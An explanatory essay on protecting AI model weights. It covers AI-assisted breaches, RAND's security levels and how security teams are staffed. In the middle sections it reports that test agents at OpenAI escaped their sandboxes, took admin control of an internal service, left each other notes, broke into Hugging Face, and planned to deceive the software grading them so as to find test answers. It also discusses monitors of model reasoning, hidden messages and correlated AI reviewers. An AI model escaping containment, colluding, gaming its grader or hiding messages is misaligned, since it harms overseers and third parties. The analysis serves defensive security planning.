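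The researchers used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions, which Anthropic offers to vetted security professionals, and carried out the later steps by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. In CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, one of them said that work that would have taken him two to three months alone took less than three days. That would be 20 to 30 times faster, but the estimate comes from someone whose company sells AI security testing. The team had also begun studying AI companies months earlier, and the three days exclude that preparation.

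Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that the breach was an ordinary failure to look after suppliers' software and staff logins, which any competent security programme should have prevented. He is right that this is conventional security work, but prompt updating might not have been enough. The image software's makers had already corrected the flaw without labelling the change as a security fix, so the version on the forum's server never received it. Somebody had to read the code to notice the flaw, and Claude greatly reduced the effort that took.

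A defender could have asked a model to do the same. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects AI to make it much easier to find and fix old flaws, and perhaps to give defenders a lasting advantage. He has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable for software that a developer controls. The argument is weaker when the flaw is in a supplier's product and the attacker needs only three days.

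### Old attacks for weaker attackers

Every step of the Hacktron attack fits a familiar type on RAND's list: a software flaw, a configuration mistake and stolen credentials. The new part was how much the stolen login gave access to. Employees can connect ChatGPT to their code, email and messages, so a thief who gets into one ChatGPT account may reach all three.

The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) reports a similar problem, which OpenAI fixed in June. An attacker could have used ordinary phishing to set up their own AI agent inside a company, rather than to steal a password. If an employee had clicked the malicious link, the agent would have had that employee's access and needed no approvals.

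So far, AI has mostly given weaker attackers better versions of old attacks. That undermines RAND's attacker classes more than its list of attacks. RAND judged 15 attacks feasible for a lone professional (OC2) and 29 for a gang of ten (OC3). If a model can do the digital work of several people, part of that gap closes, and headcount becomes a poor measure of an attacker's skill.

RAND's scores for zero-days look especially doubtful. It gave criminal gangs only 2 out of 5 for access to large numbers of them. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model, saying the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The exact risk is disputed, as 80,000 Hours notes, but a gang with a similar model would need a higher score.

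Anthropic first gave Mythos only to a few partners, so that they could find and repair flaws. Someone who stole the model's weights could use it to break into another developer.

States can use AI too. Tom's Hardware reports that China-linked hackers used it in August 2026 for an autonomous attack on Taiwan's government. But the most capable states already had the top score on more than half of the attacks RAND scored, so AI can raise the scores of weaker classes of attacker much further.

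RAND's scores also describe a single operation, and AI makes repeated attempts cheaper, so even attacks with the lowest score become more dangerous.

AI helps less with the attacks that RAND thought only states could carry out. Six of those nine depend on buildings, hardware or people, such as an armed break-in or a planted employee. A chatbot can help plan these attacks, but people still have to carry them out. Defending against states therefore remains a separate problem, although less capable attackers are gaining the digital part of what states can do. RAND expected a developer's security team to be able to find zero-days itself only from SL4 upwards. A developer may now need that ability to keep out a few determined professionals.

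### Agents that broke out of a test

The Hacktron researchers chose their target and directed the model. In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours said AI systems couldn't yet launch sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help, but the Hugging Face attack made that claim out of date.

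OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that customers' versions have so it could measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access but could fetch software packages from a shared internal service called Artifactory.

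The trouble built up over two months:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on Artifactory, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this.
- On 26 June, agents in the hacking test gained administrator control of Artifactory. An alert the next day led security staff to the test, but those on call advised that it did not have to stop.
- On 4 July, Artifactory broke down under the agents' activity. OpenAI discovered the break-in, rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
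- From 8 July, agents got out again through a flaw nobody had known about. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 19 July, another alert made OpenAI investigate. The next day it realised that its agents were probably behind the attack Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, 93% were among those 198.

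Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days, according to The Decoder. That averages about five a minute, day and night, which few security teams could follow by hand.

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, some of them gained full control of a group of machines and got tokens for the service that stores the company's passwords and keys. Someone trying to steal model weights would look for such keys. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent taking weights, and no developer of a leading model has publicly confirmed that a human or AI stole its weights.

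Most of these details come from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research also spent six days at the company for the two groups' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Who could have stopped them

The table sorts the main weaknesses by what the people fixing them need to know. The sorting is not OpenAI's.

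| What went wrong | OpenAI's response | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential | Removed it from new workloads, later cut off Artifactory | Conventional |
| Sandboxes could reach the internet through a shared service | Separate firewalls and stricter isolation | Conventional |
| A machine had a publicly known flaw | Regular automated testing for weaknesses | Conventional |
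| Early alerts did not end the tests | Clear rules on when to stop, and who decides | Conventional, with AI-specific judgement |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning focused on internal coding, not research | Extended it to training and tests | AI-specific |
| Training sometimes rewarded cheating | Changed how it rewards models | AI-specific |

A bank's security staff would recognise the failures in the first three rows. Each program should have only the access it needs, and a machine that must not reach the internet shouldn't be able to reach it through another machine. OpenAI concluded that these fundamentals "remain as vital as ever", although it thought agents would find any gap much faster than people do.

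The alert of 27 June is harder to classify. The logging worked, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. A bank would probably suspend an employee it caught doing this, but these agents were supposed to be hacking something, so somebody had to judge whether they were doing their task, making a mistake or attacking systems they weren't allowed to access.

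OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The leaders responsible for incidents did not see at the time why those signals mattered. OpenAI now wants specialists in alignment, the field that studies how to make models do what their developers intend, to respond to such incidents alongside security staff.

Those specialists can use evidence that doesn't exist for human insiders. The models often wrote out their plans, including plans to deceive the software that graded them. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI tested the system in hindsight, on models that made little effort to hide their intentions from people. 80,000 Hours warns that an AI system could hide messages in harmless-looking text, which monitoring designed for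 employees might miss.

Better training and instructions can reduce how often agents misbehave, but some still will, so ordinary isolation has to withstand the remaining attacks. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If this cut the rate from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs would still include 100 attacks, and OpenAI's investigators reviewed records of millions of runs.

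### Keeping weights from agents

An AI agent with legitimate access is an insider in RAND's sense. But according to 80,000 Hours, it may have broader access than any employee and act faster than people can intervene. It could also try to copy its own weights elsewhere, which would let it run outside the developer's control.

As part of its clean-up, OpenAI moved saved versions of the research model's weights into restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the keys. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models and locked up the weights. Six days later, OpenAI had to shut down another version that few people used. RAND lists overlooked copies like this as a risk.

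Limits on outgoing data work whatever an agent intends. The largest single file OpenAI describes the agents taking was 731 megabytes. They weren't after weights, so its size is weak evidence of how much they could have moved. But taking a whole two-terabyte model would have meant moving about 2,700 times as much, and one of OpenAI's new controls monitors for unusual volumes of data.

A rule that requires a second approval protects less when AI agents give the approvals. Suppose each of two people has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a request to copy the weights. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve it is 0.01%. Two copies of the same model, each with the same 1% error rate, may make the same mistake, so the chance that both approve could be close to 1%. Agents might also influence each other, as those at OpenAI did when some drew others into the attack through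 their notes.

A model can still be a useful reviewer. In OpenAI's early experiments, the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. A developer using a model reviewer to guard weights needs people who can test whether it fails on the same requests as the agents it reviews. Until they have tested this, leaving the second approval to a person is safer.

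## Who should be hired

Some jobs protecting model weights require knowledge of both security and AI. Employers can fill them with security professionals who learn about models, or with machine learning specialists who learn security. 80,000 Hours strongly prefers security professionals. Its 2026 career guide says most people will find it much easier to learn the AI they need than to become good enough at security.

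A developer that believes protecting weights is mostly conventional security can fill most of its security jobs without requiring AI experience. If that belief is wrong, its staff may be able to defend a network but unable to tell when an ordinary-looking research tool is leaking the weights.

### Which skill takes longer to learn

80,000 Hours gives two main reasons. The AI knowledge a newcomer needs is mostly conceptual, so people can teach it to themselves or learn it at work. Security depends more on a habit of looking for ways a system could fail. That habit takes practice, and 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to develop it. It also says that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience. That is a good reason for them to hire security people, but it doesn't show which skill is quicker to learn.

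It suggests little AI training for experienced security professionals. One option is a week-long boot camp, and it says they could start applying for jobs right away. Its advice to beginners fits the claim less well, because it suggests that they quickly become expert in one narrow subject, such as a particular way of verifying hardware. If a beginner can do that quickly, some useful security skills don't take years to learn.

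Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, gave some support for the claim in an interview that 80,000 Hours reprinted in 2025. She said some people wrongly think they aren't qualified to work at Anthropic because they lack a background in machine learning. A really strong software engineer can pick up machine learning, she said, and doing so is sometimes "pretty easy compared to the software engineering problems". For learning security, she recommended contests in which people break into systems built for the purpose, because carrying out an attack is much harder than reading about one.

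DasSarma's account is more useful than an outsider's because she had seen people make this change at a leading developer. But she was talking about software engineers in general, and she was encouraging listeners to apply at the time. The interview is also from about 2022, when Anthropic's security team was tiny and the models were much simpler to run.

In another interview in the same collection, the security expert Bruce Schneier described a job market that is easier to enter than the claim suggests. He said companies often hire people with general skills and train them in security on the job, because there are far more openings than qualified applicants, and that the field has no fixed route in, unlike medicine or law. So a machine learning engineer could probably move into security, at least at a junior level. Schneier also thought the work suits people who like breaking things more than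 building them, and a course may not give someone that preference.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told Rodriguez and Harris that there was "an enormous need" for people who understand cyber and physical security well, especially those who would prepare for future models rather than do business-as-usual security. He said people in AI security often most want more colleagues with a security background. His comments indicate that security skills were scarcer than AI skills in 2024, but he didn't say which take longer to learn. A skill can be scarce because it is slow to acquire, or because the people who have it already have good jobs elsewhere.

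Most of these people also had an interest in the answer. RAND was hiring for this kind of work when Nevo spoke, and so was Anthropic when DasSarma spoke. 80,000 Hours offers free career advice and runs a job board, which listed 91 information security jobs in March 2025, 11% of the total. An organisation that wants experienced professionals to change fields has a reason to tell them the change is easy, though that doesn't make the claim false.

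Better evidence would compare how long each kind of recruit took to become good at the same job. It would also help to know what share of security job adverts at leading developers ask for machine learning experience, since that would show what employers are willing to teach. The career guide gives neither figure, so its claim rests on the judgement of people who know the field.

How plausible the claim is depends on how much of each skill the job needs. A security engineer could probably learn in a few weeks what a training checkpoint is, why researchers fine-tune models and where forgotten copies of the weights accumulate. Learning to see how a research tool could leak weights would take longer. Finding out how far a thief could compress a model is a job for people who already train models, and a short course won't give a security specialist that expertise.

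Security skills vary just as much. A machine learning engineer can soon learn to handle passwords and permissions, but no course can replace years of defending a network against an intelligence service. The claim is therefore most convincing for jobs that need a lot of security expertise and a little knowledge of AI. Those may well be the majority, but they exclude some of the work that matters most once a developer has good basic defences.

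AI tools could strengthen the case for hiring either engineers or security professionals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said one of the company's agents found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour dealing with them (Help Net Security, *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, 2026). An engineer with little security training could use an agent the same way, though a personal website is much easier to defend than a company that spies want to break into. A security professional can also ask a model to explain how fine-tuning works.

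### What RAND asks of a security team

RAND's security levels include requirements for the security team itself.

| Level | Size of the team | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can be one person | Able to deal with a simple breach |
| SL2 | Enough qualified people to be on call at all times, on the staff or from an outside firm | Able to respond to security breaches |
| SL3 | At least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger | At least one person who has worked hands-on against state-backed hackers, or as one; experience from several leading organisations |
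| SL4 | About 100 people or more | At least ten people with experience of state-backed hacking, covering both attack and defence; a significant number who can find major zero-days |

RAND asks for security team members with more experience of states as the security level rises, but never for experience of AI. It does tell even the smallest team to follow research on AI security, and several of its other measures need people who understand models. It may have expected the company's researchers to provide that help. The staffing requirements fit the claim that security is the harder skill to find or teach, though RAND didn't make that comparison.

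For SL2, RAND asks only for people on call, so four engineers can meet the requirement by each covering one week in four from home. Keeping someone at a desk all the time would take five or six people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 and takes holidays. A small developer can also pay an outside firm to provide this cover.

At SL3, the 5% rule requires more than the minimum of two dozen people once a company has more than 480 employees. A company with 2,000 employees needs a team of 100, which is already the size RAND suggests for SL4. A developer with 5,000 would need 250 at either level. A company that large already has enough people at SL3, so moving to SL4 depends mainly on who is on the team.

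RAND sensibly applies these requirements to the team as a whole. Suppose that among 1,000 good security candidates, 100 know machine learning well and 50 have worked against intelligence services. If the two kinds of experience are unrelated, only five candidates will have both. Requiring every desirable skill in every job advert would therefore rule out most of the people a developer needs.

### Two illustrative teams

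The table divides a team of 24, the smallest that RAND accepts for SL3, and a team of 100 for SL4. RAND's requirements set these totals and the minimum number of people with experience of state-backed hackers, which is one for SL3 and ten for SL4. The rest of the split is an illustration, and no developer has published these numbers. A mixed post needs both security experience and a working knowledge of models.

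| Job | Kind of post | SL3 team | SL4 team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for intruders and responding to them | Conventional | 6 | 16 |
| Staff accounts, laptops, networks and cloud systems | Conventional | 6 | 20 |
| Suppliers, buildings, staff checks and training | Conventional | 3 | 14 |
| Looking for state-backed intruders | State-grade | 1 | 10 |
| Finding zero-days | State-grade | 0 | 8 |
| Countering spies, hidden microphones and tampering | State-grade | 0 | 4 |
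| Building and testing permitted interfaces | Mixed | 3 | 8 |
| Securing the ML stack and, at SL4, confidential computing | Mixed | 2 | 8 |
| Catching people who copy the model, and limiting AI agents | Mixed | 1 | 4 |
| Testing what answers reveal and how far the weights compress | AI-specific | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **100** |

In this illustration, 15 of the 24 posts at SL3 (63%) are conventional, compared with half of those at SL4. The biggest change is in state-grade posts, which rise from one to 22. The share of posts that need knowledge of models hardly changes, from a third at SL3 (eight of 24) to 28% at SL4.

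The claim by 80,000 Hours matters most for the mixed posts. If security professionals can learn enough about AI on the job, a developer can fill both the mixed and the conventional posts from the ordinary security market. Together these make up 21 of the 24 posts at SL3 (88%) and 70 of the 100 at SL4. If they can't, the developer can fill only 15 posts at SL3 and 50 at SL4 this way. In either case, it has to find the 22 people with state-grade skills elsewhere.

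A larger company would probably have a larger share of conventional posts. The number of laptops, accounts and offices grows with the number of employees, but the number of ways to reach the weights may not. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees has a security team of 250 at SL3, and 24 of those posts need knowledge of models, three times as many as in the small team. Those posts would make up about 10% of the larger team, compared with a third of the small one.

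Automation could instead lower the conventional share. According to Help Net Security, AI systems at OpenAI now sort almost all initial security alerts before an analyst sees them. OpenAI has also begun connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses, though people still make the decisions with serious consequences. If automation halved the number of people the small team needs to watch for intruders, conventional posts would fall from 15 of 24 to 12 of 21, or 57%.

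Using AI to sort alerts could also make the security field harder to enter. Sorting alerts is a common first job, and people who do it learn what normal activity looks like. A developer that hands the job to AI will need fewer beginners, but it will still want people with ten years' experience, and people can only gain that experience if some employer hires them as beginners.

### The people in shortest supply

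According to 80,000 Hours, the field is short of people, most of all in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. There is also an acute shortage of people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of how modern machine learning systems work.

Three of these profiles match posts in the illustrative teams. Infrastructure engineers look after the networks and data centres that hold the weights. Hardware specialists are needed for confidential computing and for any device designed to hold the weights without releasing them. People strong in both fields best suit the mixed posts. They could also teach their colleagues, so hiring even two or three of them may help the whole team.

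Verification is a less obvious match, because 80,000 Hours uses the word mostly for checking that companies and countries keep to agreements about AI, for example by tracking where powerful chips go. Most of that work is separate from protecting weights, but some of the skills are the same. An engineer who can build chips whose identity and location an inspector can verify has much of the knowledge needed to build servers whose software can be verified before they receive the key to the weights.

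National security experience isn't on this list of the worst shortages, although 80,000 Hours puts it first among the especially valuable skills. A developer aiming for SL4 may still find it harder to hire for than any skill on the list, because it needs at least ten people with that experience who are willing to leave government or a large technology company. 80,000 Hours also says it helps to be able to work in the United States and get a security clearance. Both conditions exclude many capable people for reasons unrelated to their skills.

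Experienced managers are scarce too. 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior people than senior ones, so someone who can direct junior staff is especially useful.

High demand elsewhere makes all of these people expensive. In the interview that 80,000 Hours reprinted, Holden Karnofsky said he had never seen a hiring nightmare like Open Philanthropy's long search for a security expert, which he took part in. When he asked one security professional to look out for candidates, the man laughed and said that everybody asked him that, and that all the good people already had well-paid, exciting jobs. Karnofsky also thought that a company couldn't hire a great team and expect great security the next day, because good security depends on habits and systems that take years to build. Even if a security professional can learn the necessary AI in a month, a developer may need to start recruiting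 years before it has a model that a state would want to steal.

Vetting slows recruitment further, because any new employee with access to the weights could steal them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no chief executive has 50 employees who are each at least 98% certain not to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 calls for background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. A security team can reduce the problem by giving its own members only the access they need.

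### Outside testers

A developer doesn't have to employ everyone it needs. At SL3, RAND wants an elite, well-funded outside team to attack the company's systems, with access to the code and an employee's login details. Such a team would often include people who have looked for security flaws for Microsoft or Google. At SL4, the outsiders should also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. RAND doesn't require that record of the developer's own team, so the developer may be able to hire people with some of the rarest experience for a few months at a time.

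Nevo warned that a poorly designed test can give false reassurance. The testers need digital, physical and human skills, and permission to use them. Copying the full resources of a top intelligence service would be too expensive, so he suggested giving the testers advantages that such a service would have. They might start with the plans of the security system and three cards, each of which lets them pass one obstacle as if they had a zero-day for it. If they then reach the weights, the developer can't dismiss the result by saying that a real attacker wouldn't have had the cards.

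He also thought testers' pay should depend partly on whether they succeed, and that the developer's security staff shouldn't know when a test is coming. Some companies had told him that their testers always got in but were always noticed. Noticing them isn't very reassuring if the testers earn nothing extra for staying hidden.

OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026 that it would bring in outside researchers for its next "security sprint", a short period of concentrated work on its defences. They include people from Cathedral, a start-up that had got into some of Anthropic's business systems, which became public only days before the announcement. It is less clear whether Cathedral can imitate an intelligence service that bribes employees and hides microphones.

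### When managers put speed first

Good security staff can't protect much if managers ignore them. At SL4, RAND requires the security team to have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises that executives, product managers or researchers want. The team should be able to veto changes to products and working conditions, even commercially important ones. At SL2, RAND asks only that managers publicly support security, and SL3 adds no veto. A company could therefore hire everyone RAND recommends for SL3 and still overrule them to meet a launch date.

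Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra protections followed.

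These two employees already understood the problem, which was partly specific to AI. They needed somebody with the power to delay the tests. Hiring a third person who agreed with them but came without that power might have made no difference.

On 3 November, the day after OpenAI announced its security sprint, Reuters reported on earlier staff warnings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, The Indian Express reports. Employees went to senior leaders and the board, and some thought afterward that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 one researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk that China could infiltrate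 the company and study its technology.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He thinks they care more about moving fast than about being secure, even against America's greatest adversaries.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The company also pointed to its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, after some of the events Reuters describes.

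The criticism comes mostly from unnamed people, and DePue gave a general opinion rather than an example. The emails are stronger evidence, because the New York Times saw them and they date from well after Stuckey's arrival. But two emails aren't enough to establish how often OpenAI's managers overrule security staff, or whether other developers do so less.

Authority can't replace skill either. When an alert in June 2026 led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were misusing an internal service, the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The power to veto the test would not have helped, because they didn't realise they should stop it. The emails and the June alert came within months of each other at the same company, so a developer can have both problems at once.

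Companies can also add people to security work faster by reassigning engineers than by hiring. In August, in response to the summer's incidents, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, one person told Reuters.

OpenAI's temporary transfer of production engineers to security work also tests the claim that engineers can learn security. These engineers know how the company's systems work, but most of them probably aren't security specialists, so OpenAI seems to have decided that they could learn enough to be useful. That may be right for jobs such as separating networks and removing old permissions, especially if experienced security staff direct them. It doesn't mean that they could plan a defence against an intelligence service. OpenAI hasn't published results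 showing how well the transfer worked, and it may end as soon as the next product needs engineers.

A security professional considering a job at an AI developer has good reason to ask when the security team last delayed a launch and who could have overruled that decision, as well as how large the team is.
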